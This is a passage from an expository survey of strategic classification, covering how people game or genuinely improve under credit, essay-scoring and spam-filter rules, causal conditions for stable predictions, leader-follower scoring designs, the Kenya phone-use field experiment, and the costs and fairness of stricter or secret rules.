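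The result requires hidden influences to matter only within a limited range that everyone is able to leave. Increasing the feature must never make the label worse, and nothing else about the outcome can be random. The last condition fails for a borrower who might lose a job or fall ill. In Góis and colleagues' simulations, when people could make only small changes, the best classifier still used a feature that was merely correlated with the label. As people became able to make larger changes, it gave that feature less weight and eventually none.

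When the outcome is partly random, Góis and colleagues divide a classifier's loss into three parts, which are the randomness, the information missing from its features, and the error from a relation that no longer holds. If the causes are independent of anything hidden, a rule that uses only the causes and fits them perfectly has none of the third part, so its loss has an upper limit. A rule that also uses merely correlated features has no such limit under log loss, which is larger for more confident mistakes. The loss is 4.6 when the rule gives a 1% chance to something that then happens, and 9.2 when it gives a 0.01% chance. The upper limit for the rule that uses only causes can still be high, and that rule usually has more information missing.

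Kühne and colleagues describe an American credit-scoring dispute involving authorised users, people who are added to someone else's credit card and have the card's history added to their own credit record. Companies began to sell places on strangers' old, well-kept accounts for $1,000 to $2,000. Customers never received the card, and buying a place did not make them more likely to repay their debts. One study estimated that adding such an account would lift 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher category.

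In 2007 the scoring company FICO announced that its next model would ignore these accounts. Critics warned that this might break a rule requiring lenders to consider accounts that married couples share, so FICO gave the accounts less weight instead. Ignoring them would not have measurably changed overall accuracy, but it would have made scores significantly less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

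### Essays

Whether an essay's features cause the label depends on which label the scorer is supposed to predict. It could be the writer's ability or the mark a careful reader would give the text.

```
writer's ability → text → reader's mark
memorised passages → text
```

If the label is the reader's mark, the text causes it. A scorer that responded to a text exactly as the reader does would stay accurate whatever candidates did. Real scorers measure only some properties of the text, and these have confounders. Having more to say tends to make writers write more and also earns them a better mark, so the invented weight of 0.6 points per hundred words includes credit for the ideas that usually come with those words. Similarly, correcting spelling mistakes may please a reader, but a spellchecker doesn't supply the other skills that good spellers tend to have.

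A writer can add a hundred words to an essay by developing an example well or by repeating the previous paragraph. The exact condition has to hold for the changes people will make, which are likely to be the easiest ones. It failed for e-rater, which gave meaningless BABEL essays higher marks when they were longer. The language-model scorer that Walsh and Ivan tested did better, since padding hardly changed its marks.

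If the label is the writer's ability, the whole text is an effect of that ability. Reading the text more carefully does not remove the problem, because a memorised essay may fully deserve its mark. Exam boards can instead use supervision and unfamiliar questions, which make the text harder to change except by writing better, and would do the same for the programming test. These measures work less well against memorised templates like those in Pearson's test.

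Developers generally train essay scorers on human raters' marks, even when the score is meant to measure ability. For essays written without trying to game the scorer, those marks track ability closely enough that this may not matter much. Once candidates adapt, a scorer's marks can match the raters' perfectly while becoming a worse and worse measure of ability. Comparing the two sets of marks would not uncover the problem, because the same essays would mislead the raters too.

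### Emails

An advertisement for watches is spam to someone who never asked for it but legitimate mail to a subscriber. The label therefore depends on the offer, who sent it and whether the recipient wants it.

Words like "meeting" and "Thursday" fail the condition because they are effects of ordinary correspondence, and a spammer can add them to any advertisement. Graham's private vocabulary is an effect too, and it stays informative only as long as spammers can't guess it.

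An email's offer is a cause of its spam label. If a spammer stops selling fake watches and starts sending people something they asked for, the emails are no longer spam. But a filter can't observe the offer directly, so it has to infer it from the words, pictures and links, which are effects of the offer. Spammers can change some of these more easily than others. Language models have made rewording easy, but the link still has to lead to the seller.

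A domain's record of complaints is an effect of the mail it has already sent. Authentication makes it hard for a spammer to use another domain's record by forging its address. The owner of a domain can improve its record by sending mail that people want, and its future mail is then less likely to be spam, as the filter predicts. A spammer can still get a good record without earning it by hijacking a reputable account, much as a borrower can by renting a place on a stranger's credit card. Registering a new domain only removes a bad record, and a filter can be cautious with domains that have no record, although this also delays mail from honest newcomers.

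## Why rewarding real improvement requires causal knowledge

Predictions stay accurate when they rely on features with a stable relation to the label, but an exam board may also want its scoring to help people write better. An insurer's rule based on drivers' ages stays accurate without making anyone safer, since nobody can change their age. A rule can also make people better at something while becoming a less accurate measure of it.

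### Measuring improvement

Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a classifier f produces as the difference between two averages:

```
I(f) = average label after people respond to f − average label if nobody responds
```

Measuring improvement means comparing the same people with and without their response to the classifier. Suppose applicants with 100 open-source contributions are better programmers than applicants with 50. Improvement is how much better the applicants with 50 become by making another 50, not the existing difference between the two groups.

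Miller and colleagues say a classifier produces improvement if I(f) is above zero, and they call every other case gaming, even if people's responses make them worse. Because I(f) is an average, it can also hide losses. If a rule makes 60% of pupils better by one point and 40% worse by one point, I(f) is 0.2. A second version of the definition, applied to people with the same starting features, would reveal this split if the two groups started with different features.

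### A score that improves people by accident

A score can produce improvement even if it uses only an effect of the label. In an example from Miller and colleagues, X is a cause of the label Y, and Z is an effect of it. We can think of X as how much a pupil practises writing, Y as the pupil's ability and Z as an exam mark:

```
X = noise
Y = X + noise
Z = Y + noise
```

Each noise term has a variance of 1, and the score is simply Z. Pupils can raise their practice by a and their mark by b in total, partly through exam tricks. Let the cost matrix be [[1.25, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]], which means:

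```
cost = ½ × (1.25a² − ab + b²)
```

The term −ab makes it cheaper to change practice and the mark together than separately. This makes sense if pupils who practise also find exam tricks easier to learn. A pupil's best response maximises b minus the cost:

```
setting the slope for a to zero:  1.25a − 0.5b = 0  →  a = 0.4b
setting the slope for b to zero:  1 − b + 0.5a = 0  →  b = 1.25, a = 0.5
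```

Practice rises by 0.5, so ability does too, and the mark rises by 1.25. The net benefit is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for a pupil who only learns tricks. The score therefore leads pupils to practise, even though practice is not one of its inputs.

With other costs, the same score can do nothing for pupils or harm them.

| Cost matrix | Change in practice | Change in ability | Change in mark |
|---|---|---|---|
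| [[1.25, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]] | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.25 |
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| [[1.25, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.25 |

The last row might describe pupils who learn exam tricks instead of practising. An exam board that saw only the marks could not tell this row from the first.

Even in the first row, the score becomes less accurate. Marks rise by 0.75 more than ability, and the mean squared error goes from 1 to 1.56. Subtracting 0.75 from every mark would correct this, but only because all the pupils respond the same way.

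### From good incentives to causal arrows

Suppose a procedure could take old data and a measure of how hard each feature is to change, then either find a classifier that would produce improvement or correctly report that none exists. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who had this procedure, and already knew which variables in a causal diagram were connected, could work out the direction of every arrow by running the procedure once per arrow.

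Take the arrow between open-source contributions and skill:

1. Make skill the label and everything else a feature. Add a copy of the number of contributions, which keeps its original value.
2. Set the costs so that changing contributions is free and any other change costs more than the score could repay. Anyone who responds even roughly sensibly will then change only their contributions.
3. Run the procedure. If it finds a classifier, the arrow runs from contributions to skill. If it reports that none exists, the arrow runs from skill to contributions.

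If contributing builds skill, some change in contributions raises average skill. A classifier can reward exactly that change, so the procedure has to return a suitable classifier. The copy records how many contributions a person started with, because the right change may depend on that number. If skill leads to contributions instead, changing contributions cannot affect skill, and the procedure has to report failure.

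If contributions and skill both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relation, the old records can't show whether contributions cause skill or skill causes contributions, however many records there are. A procedure that always identified the right direction would therefore need causal knowledge from outside those records.

The proof assumes that the diagram has no loops or hidden confounders and that, for every arrow, some change in the cause raises the average of the effect. Miller and colleagues show that the second assumption holds for a broad class of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It fails for a fair bet, where raising the stake changes how much a gambler might win or lose but not the average winnings. The procedure would then report failure even though the stake affects the outcome.

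Some earlier research relied on causal knowledge implicitly, by assuming a cost function in which changes that do not improve the label have no cost and larger improvements cost more. Anyone who can write down such a function already knows what causes the label to improve. In a linear model, they can identify the causes by checking whether raising or lowering each feature has a cost.

Miller and colleagues say that these are "not hardness results per se", since they add no obstacle beyond the usual difficulty of learning causes from data. The theorem is about a procedure that works on every problem, including those with very artificial cost functions. An exam board needs only one good rule, and it may know from teachers that practice helps, though it can't confirm this from old exam records alone.

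### Learning from people's responses

An institution can also publish a rule and observe the results. In the causal diagrams, this is an intervention, and it can reveal effects that old records do not. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) uses this approach to find the rule that improves people most.

The institution first uses a rule that rewards nothing and records the average outcome. It then rewards one feature at a time and records how much the average rises. If rewarding practice essays raises later writing ability by 0.3 and rewarding vocabulary raises it by 0.1, the best rule gives practice essays three times the weight of vocabulary. With d features this takes d + 1 rounds, or a single round if separate groups get different rules at the same time. The institution doesn't need to know what people did to change their features. But the gains add up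 this way only if people's responses grow in proportion to the weights, which the model assumes.

Shavit and colleagues also explain why knowing the effect of each feature may not be enough. In their invented example, an insurer can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how carefully they drive.

| Feature rewarded | Effect of the feature itself on safety | What people do to get it | Total effect on safety |
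|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | 0 | Buy a new car and drive carefully to protect it | +2 |
| Driving a minivan | 0 | Buy a minivan | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | +1 | Learn to ride and become more reckless | −1 |

Knowing how motorcyclists behave makes a driver safer, so a motorcycle licence has a positive causal effect on safety. Rewarding the licence still causes more accidents, because of what people do to get one. Driving a minivan may help predict safety, since many minivan drivers are careful parents, but rewarding it makes nobody safer. The insurer therefore has to decide whether it wants accurate predictions, safer drivers or correct estimates of causal effects.

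A bank might be unwilling to ignore most of what it knows about its customers for several rounds. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) shows that retraining on all the data so far can sometimes reveal the causes instead. Suppose a university finds that school grades and the make of the parents' car both predict success. If its formula rewards expensive cars, families will rent them for the visit day. Cars then predict success less well, and retraining lowers their weight. If the formula rewards grades and pupils respond by studying, they also do better at university, so grades keep their weight.

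This works only for features that people change. Suppose everyone starts with the same values of two features, and raising the first by one unit improves the label by 1 while raising the second by one unit improves it by 2. If the initial rule favours the first feature, people change only that one. The new data then contain no information about the second feature's effect, so a program designed to keep weights small gives it a weight of zero, and nobody ever changes it. Bechavod and colleagues solve this by putting a large weight on a feature nobody has changed yet. They prove that this eventually reveals every feature's effect, but it brings back some of the arbitrary rules that the bank wanted to avoid.

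The changes also have to be real. If pupils get better grades by cheating, the data will make grades look useless even if studying helps.

### Published rules as instruments

Even after retraining, a model can misestimate a feature's effect if there is a hidden confounder. In the earlier example where interested pupils practised more, retraining still gave practice a slope of 1.25, although its true effect on writing quality was 1.

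*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing people who faced different rules. Suppose a scorer gives practice a weight of 0.5 for a random half of the pupils and 1.0 for the other half, and each pupil adds practice equal to twice their weight.

| Weight on practice | Average extra practice | Average gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
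| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The second group practises one unit more and writes one unit better, so the effect of practice is 1. Interest does not distort the comparison, because both groups are equally interested on average. An ordinary regression on the same pupils would estimate the effect at 1.44, because the more interested pupils in each group still practise more.

Statisticians call the weight in this example an instrument. It has to meet three conditions:

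- The rule changes people's features.
- It affects the outcome only through those features.
- It is unrelated to people's hidden traits, for example because the institution chose it at random.

Old data is enough if past rules varied for reasons unrelated to who was applying. Two different rules are enough for one feature, but ten features require at least eleven rules that differ in independent ways.

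The second condition fails for the insurer that rewards car ownership, because new owners also drive more carefully and the insurer doesn't measure that change. Dividing the gain in safety by the rise in car ownership would wrongly attribute the effect of careful driving to owning a car. Shavit and colleagues' simpler comparison of average outcomes would still correctly show that the rule makes people safer.

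Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants based on the records of 1,000 students. They designed the simulation so that school grades affected college grades but SAT scores did not, and gave disadvantaged applicants lower starting scores and lower college grades. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that an extra 100 points on the SAT raised the college grade average by about 0.05. The estimate from the instrument approached the correct value of zero over 5,000 rounds, and its error roughly halved each time the number of applicants quadrupled.

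This shows that the method can recover an effect when its assumptions hold, but it is not evidence about the real SAT. The simulated applicants knew the rule and responded rationally, and all the relations were linear. Harris and colleagues say that anyone using the method would have to check these assumptions first.

### Staying accurate when labels may change

An institution that cares only about accuracy may still need to know whether people's responses change their labels. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that causal and non-causal features create different problems, which require different data.

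If a feature does not cause the label, changing the feature leaves the label the same. In the pass-mark example, essays that would have scored between 2.4 and 3.0 without padding all ended up at 3.0. An exam board that knows how people respond can use unpadded essays to calculate the average quality at 3.0 before it deploys the scorer. Collecting more essays afterwards will not help it identify which of those at 3.0 were padded.

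When causes have no hidden confounder, the main problem is that people may move to values that were rare in the old data. Data from after deployment show what happens at those values. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method uses data from both before and after deployment. It retrains over ten rounds, and the early rounds are designed to encourage people to move to values for which there is little data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on card fraud data | Accuracy on spam data |
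|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Assumes responses never change labels | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Allows for changes in labels | 87.8% | 92.7% |

On the card fraud data, the third classifier led 13.8% of people to change from a bad label to a good one, but this took them a lot of effort. Welfare, measured as the average benefit of the decisions minus people's effort, fell from 0.25 under the classifier that ignored responses to −0.65 under the third. A rule can therefore produce improvement in Miller and colleagues' sense and still leave people worse off.

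The features came from real data, but a program simulated the responses and the new labels. The method also needs a list of which features are causes. When Horowitz and Rosenfeld added random mistakes to that list, accuracy fell slowly, while discarding the same features made it fall sharply. Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, cautiously treat any changeable feature with an unknown effect as one that people can only game.

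### When nobody knows the new labels

Before deployment, an institution has no labels for people who have responded to its rule. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, estimate those labels from the old data. They assume that the exact condition from the previous section holds, so people who move to new feature values are as likely to have a good label as those already there. Their guarantee on the classifier's error includes a term proportional to the largest error in that estimate.

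They also advise institutions that can't make a good estimate to treat every change as gaming. Suppose half the essays with an honest score of 3.0 are good, essays with higher honest scores are more likely to be good, and candidates will raise their scores by up to 0.6 to pass. A board that expects only gaming moves the pass mark from 3.0 to 3.6.

| Honest score | Pass mark of 3.0 | Pass mark of 3.6 |
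|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 3.0 | Rise to 3.0 and pass, and half of these decisions are wrong | Stay and fail, and fewer than half are wrong |
| 3.0 to 3.6 | Pass without changing anything | Rise to 3.6 and pass, and are more likely to deserve it |

Neither group gets more wrong decisions under the higher mark, and nobody else is affected. If the changes are pure gaming, the higher mark passes the same people as an honest exam would. Raising the mark to 3.6 may still be too cautious, because the best pass mark is between 3.0 and 3.6 if people improve as Shrivastava and colleagues assume. The more qualified candidates also have to do extra work to pass.

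The theorem compares the best possible classifiers, and trained ones don't always rank in the order it predicts. On law school data, a classifier trained to expect only gaming had an error rate of 30.1%, compared with 5.3% for one that ignored people's responses and 4.7% for Shrivastava and colleagues' own method. On income data the order was as predicted, with error rates of 19.5% for the classifier that expected only gaming, 40.6% for the one that ignored responses and 6.4% for their method.

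Those tests simulated the new labels by assuming that the old relation still holds. For an essay scorer, this would mean assuming that a padded essay is as good as an honest one of the same length. The method therefore deals with missing labels but doesn't determine whether a change is an improvement.

### What an exam board would have to do

Podimata notes that the field still has to find a concrete application where institutions can deploy these methods and compare them with others. Essay scoring might be suitable because exam boards control the scoring rule and test new people all the time. A board would still need to know, for example, whether rewarding rarer words makes people better writers.

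Rewarding real improvement would require a measure of writing ability that candidates can't raise with the tricks that fool an automated scorer. A human mark for the exam essay would not be enough, because a memorised passage can mislead the marker too. A supervised essay on an unfamiliar question several months later would be better. Marks for written work at university would also help, but they exist only for candidates who got in.

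The board would then have to publish at least two scoring rules and randomly assign candidates to them early enough for people to prepare. Two identical essays could get different marks, and one of the writers might lose a university place as a result. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that random rules may seem unfair, and suggest keeping the differences within limits people would accept.

The comparison needs far more pupils when the two weights are closer together. In the practice example, with 1,000 pupils under each rule, the estimated effect of practice has a standard error of about 0.045. If the two weights differed by only a tenth as much, the board would need 100,000 pupils under each rule for the same precision. Coaches would also make the comparison harder if they taught everyone to prepare for both rules.

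Shavit and colleagues say that their methods suit decisions whose results appear quickly, and that accuracy suffers while the experiment is running. They also assume new people in every round, but many exam candidates retake the test after preparing for an earlier rule. Testing all ten of e-rater's features one at a time would require eleven groups or eleven rounds, so an exam board would probably have to choose one or two features.

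A fairer option would be to leave the exam unchanged and pay volunteers, as Björkegren and colleagues paid people in Kenya to change how they used their phones. One group could earn money for using rarer words in practice essays, another for writing longer ones, and a third could get a fixed fee. All three would then write a supervised essay for human markers who didn't know which group each writer was in. This would show whether working on vocabulary for a few weeks makes people write better. It would be weaker evidence about candidates who have a university place at stake and a coach who knows easier ways to raise the score.

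## Building scorers that anticipate the response

An institution that can predict how people will respond to its scorer can allow for that response in advance instead of retraining afterwards. An exam board that expects padding to add 0.6 points can set its pass mark at 3.6 instead of 3.0. Economists call this a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The leader commits to the rule that will work best once the followers have seen it and chosen their best response.

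### A spammer's cheapest change and the filter's reply

The spam game that Dalvi and colleagues studied in 2004 has a slightly different order of moves. It begins with an ordinary naive Bayes filter, which the spammer expects to stay the same. The spammer looks for the smallest set of changes that will get the message delivered. This search is manageable because each word adds a separate amount to the filter's total. In the mailbox example, the spammer who sent "cheap watches click" had to add "meeting", "Thursday" and "attached".

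The filter can do the same calculation. When a message arrives, it works out which advertisements a spammer could have disguised this way, and includes their probability when it estimates the odds of spam. About 0.3% of the spam in the example contains "cheap", "watches" and "click". Only about two legitimate messages in 100 million contain those words and the three added to disguise them. If every spammer with this advertisement adds the same three words, the odds that the disguised message is spam are about 100,000 to one, compared with 800 to one for the plain advertisement. If only one such spammer in a hundred adds them, the odds are still about 1,000 to one. These odds are too extreme, because they assume that words occur independently, but the disguise clearly makes the advertisement easier to catch.

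In Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, a filter adjusted in this way did much better than ordinary naive Bayes against simulated spammers who made the smallest changes needed to evade detection. But those spammers were responding to the unadjusted filter. Spammers who expected the adjustment would choose different words, and the calculation does not account for that.

### Committing to a rule first

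In the model of Hardt and colleagues, the designer chooses a classifier first, and people then respond to it. They treat every change people make as gaming, so they measure accuracy against people's original labels. The designer knows how hard each change is to make but has to learn about the labels from examples.

The problem is easy when costs are separable, meaning that each set of features has an effort level and changing one set into another takes the difference between their levels. Suppose every hundred words of an essay take one unit of effort, every memorised phrase takes half a unit, and passing is worth two units. A board passes essays with 400 words and four phrases, which total 6 units. Passing is then worth the effort for everyone whose original essay totals more than 4 units, whatever its mixture of words and phrases. A rule that required only a total of 6 units would pass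 exactly the same people.

The designer therefore only needs to choose one number, the cutoff. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm tries each possible cutoff on the labelled examples, counts the mistakes that cutoff would make if everyone within reach moved up to it, and keeps the one with the fewest. This works even if the labels follow a pattern too complicated for ordinary methods to learn efficiently, because no published rule could reproduce that detail once people had moved.

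"Near-optimal" here means close to the best accuracy achievable after people respond, which may be poor. How hard each feature is to change determines how much it counts, and the labels determine only the cutoff. The scorer therefore ignores a feature that people can change freely, however well it predicted the label before. The published bound requires about 400,000 labelled examples to come within ten percentage points of the best possible accuracy with 95% confidence, although finding a single cutoff should usually take far fewer.

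Separable costs also imply that people can trade one feature for another. In the essay example, a writer who cut a hundred words could add two memorised phrases at no cost. This trade is implausible for essays but makes more sense for spam, where the price can represent what a message is worth to its sender. A spammer who removes the link to a shop loses money but might recover some of it by adding a phone number.

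Some more complicated costs are the minimum of several separable costs, as when a candidate can either pad an essay or pay for a course. The algorithm can handle these, but its running time grows very quickly with the number of separable costs. With 1,000 examples, there are about a million combinations of cutoffs for two separable costs and about 10¹⁵ for five.

Hardt and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for general costs, even if the costs behave like ordinary distances and the designer knows every label. Accepting one set of features also lets in everyone who would find it worthwhile to change their features to match, so the designer can't decide about each set separately. The proof shows that a method that always made these decisions well could also solve a famously hard type of logic puzzle. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always get extremely close to the best accuracy.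 The proof does not rule out getting within, say, one percentage point, or doing well on the populations that institutions encounter.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places, half of which were spam. They used 15 features and gave each a rough value for how much a spammer would lose by changing it. A spammer would lose something by removing web links or phone numbers, but almost nothing by changing the number of words. They compared their rule with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that had done well on the same data.

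The researchers used real reviews but simulated the gaming, with costs they call "rather arbitrary". They therefore made the simulated spammers' true costs differ from those the algorithm assumed. Their rule still beat the standard classifier, even when there was only a small amount of gaming. Mixtures of the two often did better than either, because they kept some of the standard classifier's information about what spam looks like. The simplest mixture keeps the standard classifier's weights and changes only its cutoff.

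### A weight chosen in advance

If people benefit from every extra point, the designer can make gaming less worthwhile by giving the feature a smaller weight. In the worked example with one feature, the error after subtracting a constant has three parts:

```
error = (1 − w)² + w² + σ²w⁴
```

The first part comes from giving the label too little weight, the second from noise and the third from differences in gaming. With a variance σ² of 4 in gaming ability, the best weight is where the slope of the error is zero:

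```
chosen in advance:    −2 + 4w + 16w³ = 0   →   w = 0.341, error = 0.605
reached by refitting: −2 + 4w +  8w³ = 0   →   w = 0.385, error = 0.615
```

The two equations differ because refitting treats the current amount of gaming as fixed, while someone choosing the weight in advance also accounts for the extra gaming that a larger weight would cause.

| | Weight, σ² = 4 | Error | Weight, σ² = 100 | Error |
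|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to honest data | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 6.75 |
| Repeated retraining | 0.385 | 0.615 | 0.46 and 0.04 in turn | 2.88 on average |
| Chosen in advance | 0.341 | 0.605 | 0.152 | 0.80 |

When retraining settles, choosing the scorer in advance hardly improves accuracy, but it reduces the average effort people waste on gaming from 0.30 to 0.23. The gain is large when retraining would have cycled.

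The institution also has to resist refitting the rule later. On the data that a weight of 0.341 produces, the best-fitting weight is 0.406. Switching to it would lower the error to 0.594 until people respond, and then raise it to 0.626. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, name Google's search results and government benefits as cases where a designer may be able to commit to a rule. Lenders who use credit scores compete, so each will use whatever weight fits best at the time. Keeping the weight lower would take regulation or an agreement between lenders.

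### A field test in Kenya

The phone experiment in Kenya tested rules of this kind on real people. In weeks without a task, the researchers recorded people's normal phone use. In weeks when the app rewarded a single behaviour, it set the amount at random, and the size of people's response showed how costly that behaviour was to change. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports that making an extra call is about 14 times as costly as sending an extra text, and receiving an extra call about 32 times.

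The researchers then calculated two rules for each characteristic they wanted to predict. One came from LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful features. The other, which they call strategy-robust, minimised the error they expected after people had responded. The appendix gives these weights for predicting income, in Kenyan shillings:

| Behaviour | LASSO | Strategy-robust |
|---|---|---|
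| Each text sent | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Each text received | +0.14 | not used |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | not used | −0.12 |
| Each call made | +0.66 | +0.53 |

Because texts are easy to change, the robust rule cuts the weight on texts sent by four fifths, but the weight on calls by only a fifth.

In the last phase, when the app paid people according to how it classified them, both the rule a person faced and whether the app disclosed it were random. Those who saw the rule got the formula in plain language and sliders for trying out different numbers of calls and texts. After seeing the formula for a characteristic, a person never got a challenge for that characteristic with the formula hidden.

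In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) found that disclosure reduced the performance of the LASSO rules by 23% and that of the robust rules by 9.3%. The robust rules therefore avoided 59% of the loss from disclosure. The standard error is 18.7 percentage points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anything from about a fifth of the loss to nearly all of it.

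This is much better evidence than a simulation, because real people gamed the rules and the researchers had estimated the costs of doing so beforehand. But the robust rules mostly prevented harm, and did not make phone use a good guide to income. The appendix predicts a typical error of $3.88 for the LASSO income rule once disclosed, and $3.59 for the robust one. Phone use predicts income so poorly that paying everyone the same would have given an error of about $3.60. For intelligence, the predicted errors of the two rules were almost identical. A lender with better data would have more accuracy to protect, but its customers would also have more at stake than a few dollars a week.

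### When the costs are wrong

Most institutions don't know how hard it is for people to change their features, and can't easily run a 16-week experiment to find out. They could still benefit from a rough estimate. Suppose the institution in the worked example misjudges the standard deviation of people's gaming ability.

| True standard deviation | Error if it ignores gaming | If it assumes 2 | If it assumes 4 |
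|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.605 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Being wrong by a factor of two in either direction worsens the result by less than 0.1, and is far better than ignoring gaming altogether. The figures in the table depend on the institution being able to correct the average score once it sees some responses.

The results are less reassuring in a harsher simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, where the most informative of three features is also the easiest to change. After people respond, ordinary regression has a mean squared error of 3,961, compared with 1.9 for the robust rule with correct costs. The robust rule's error rises to 10.8 if the designer thinks changes cost twice as much as they do and overlooks how changing one feature affects the cost of changing another. That is still far below 3,961, but it is about what the designer would get by giving everyone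 the same score.

A rule built on rough cost estimates can still be a good starting point for retraining. In the same simulation, two rounds of retraining on all the data so far reduced its error from 10.8 to 2.5. When retraining started from ordinary regression instead, the error was 626 after the first round and 8.4 after the second, and it took about a thousand rounds to reach 2.0. In a real deployment, the first few of those rules would have been applied to customers.

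Asking people is cheaper than running an experiment, but the answers can be misleading. When Björkegren and colleagues surveyed people about how they would respond to payments, the answers implied that an extra call was only 1.4 times as costly as an extra text. The resulting rule still achieved about four fifths of the predicted improvement for income, with a typical error of $3.64, but it achieved none of the predicted improvement for intelligence.

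Using only causes of the label also assumes something about how hard each feature is to manipulate. Björkegren and colleagues point out that selecting features for their stability treats the chosen ones as impossible to manipulate and the rest as effortless to manipulate. The robust rule in Kenya allowed for levels of difficulty between those extremes, so it could keep texts at a low weight. But it treats all changes as gaming, and would wrongly discourage studying if applied to pupils.

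The designer can also prepare for a range of costs. Podimata describes work by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld in which the designer picks the rule with the best worst-case result over that range. They show that planning for a single assumed cost gives no useful guarantee unless the assumption is exactly right. However, a rule chosen for the worst case may be stricter than necessary, and honest people then have to meet it.

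### Who pays for a stricter rule

Raising a pass mark to offset padding forces some candidates who deserve to pass to pad their essays too. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli and colleagues (2019) call the average cost to qualified people of getting accepted the social burden. Suppose the honest scores of good essays are spread evenly between 3.0 and 4.0. With a pass mark of 3.0, their writers don't need to pad. With a mark of 3.6, the board makes fewer mistakes, but three in five of these writers have to pad, adding an average of 30 words across all good essays. Milli and colleagues prove that, in their model, any more cautious cutoff that improves accuracy also increases the social burden.

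The result depends on what the rule rewards. In the worked example with a continuous score, anticipating gaming lowered the weight and saved people effort. An institution can also try to minimise people's effort directly. Björkegren and colleagues' method has an optional term for this, but a company that cares only about its own errors has no reason to use it.

The burden may also fall unequally. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study two groups, one of which finds it harder to change its features. Suppose candidates who can afford coaching can raise their scores by 0.6, others can raise theirs by only 0.2, and an honest score of 3.0 deserves to pass.

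| Pass mark | Coached candidates | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | Those from 2.6 to 3.0 wrongly pass | No mistakes |
| 3.4 | Those from 2.8 to 3.0 wrongly pass | Those from 3.0 to 3.2 wrongly fail |
| 3.6 | No mistakes | Those from 3.0 to 3.4 wrongly fail |

Every pass mark in the table favours the coached candidates, and between 3.2 and 3.6 both kinds of mistake occur at once. Hu and colleagues show that this pattern is typical when one group finds it harder to adapt to the scorer.

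Separate pass marks of 3.6 and 3.2 would remove the mistakes in this example, but the board would have to know who had been coached and defend holding them to a different mark. In Kenya, knowing people's groups would not have helped much. People who said they had good technical skills found gaming only about 10% easier, and most of the variation came from differences the researchers could not observe.

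Hu and colleagues found cases where subsidising the disadvantaged group's coaching to make scoring fairer benefits only the institution and leaves both groups worse off. The institution can respond to the lower costs by becoming stricter, and the extra effort needed to qualify may then outweigh the subsidy.

Making the pass decision partly random can reduce both the effort candidates put into padding and the advantage of coaching. Suppose the chance of passing rises steadily from zero at a score of 2.6 to certainty at 3.4, and that adding 0.6 points by padding takes a coached candidate as much effort as passing is worth. Another 0.1 points then raises that candidate's chance of passing by 12.5 percentage points, but the effort would be justified only by a rise of about 17. Padding is even less worthwhile for candidates without coaching, so nobody gains by it. The drawback is that some good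 essays fail by chance and some weaker ones pass. Podimata reports that Braverman and Garg found randomised rules may be necessary for the highest accuracy, and notes that using them could be legally difficult.

### Secret rules and partly secret ones

Keeping a rule secret may not avoid these drawbacks. People can't aim at a pass mark they don't know, and secrecy helped both kinds of rule in Kenya, but a rule designed for people who respond to it can fail if they don't know enough to do so.

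Suppose the exam board sets its pass mark at 3.6 to allow for padding without telling candidates, who still believe it is 3.0. Those whose unpadded essays score between 3.0 and 3.6 think they are safe, add no padding and fail. If the board had published the mark, they would have padded their essays and passed, and the board would have made the right decisions.

Ghalme and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the increase in error from hiding such a rule the price of opacity. They give conditions under which it is positive, and then even an institution that cares only about accuracy should publish its rule. The price can also be negative. If the board had naively set its mark at 3.0 and candidates wrongly believed it was higher, many of those below 3.0 would have given up, and secrecy would have reduced the error.

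An institution can also disclose part of a rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), it publishes several possible rules, one of which is real. Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people are cautious and make a change only if it would get them accepted under every rule on the list. For example, a company could announce that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Applicants who are good at both don't need to prepare further. Those who are good at only one have to learn the other to be sure of passing, and some will decide that it isn't worth the effort.

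The exam board could likewise announce that the pass mark is between 3.0 and 3.6, when it is really 3.0. Cautious candidates aim for 3.6. Those whose unpadded essays score below 3.0 can't reach it, so they don't pad and rightly fail. Those above 3.0 pass whether or not they pad, so a good candidate who refuses to pad is safer than under a published mark of 3.6. Most will still pad, because they don't know the real mark. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding only the cutoff in this way has the same effect as making every change take more effort. It can bring accuracy back towards its level without gaming, but not above it.

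Hiding the weights can do more. Cautious people have to satisfy several formulas at once, so together the formulas can separate groups that no single weighted sum could. Hikri and Rosenfeld show this on artificial data constructed to need three such formulas:

| Published | Accuracy after people respond |
|---|---|
| One rule that ignores responses | 62.9% |
| One rule that anticipates them | 88.4% |
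| Two possible rules | 94.5% |
| Three possible rules | 99.2% |

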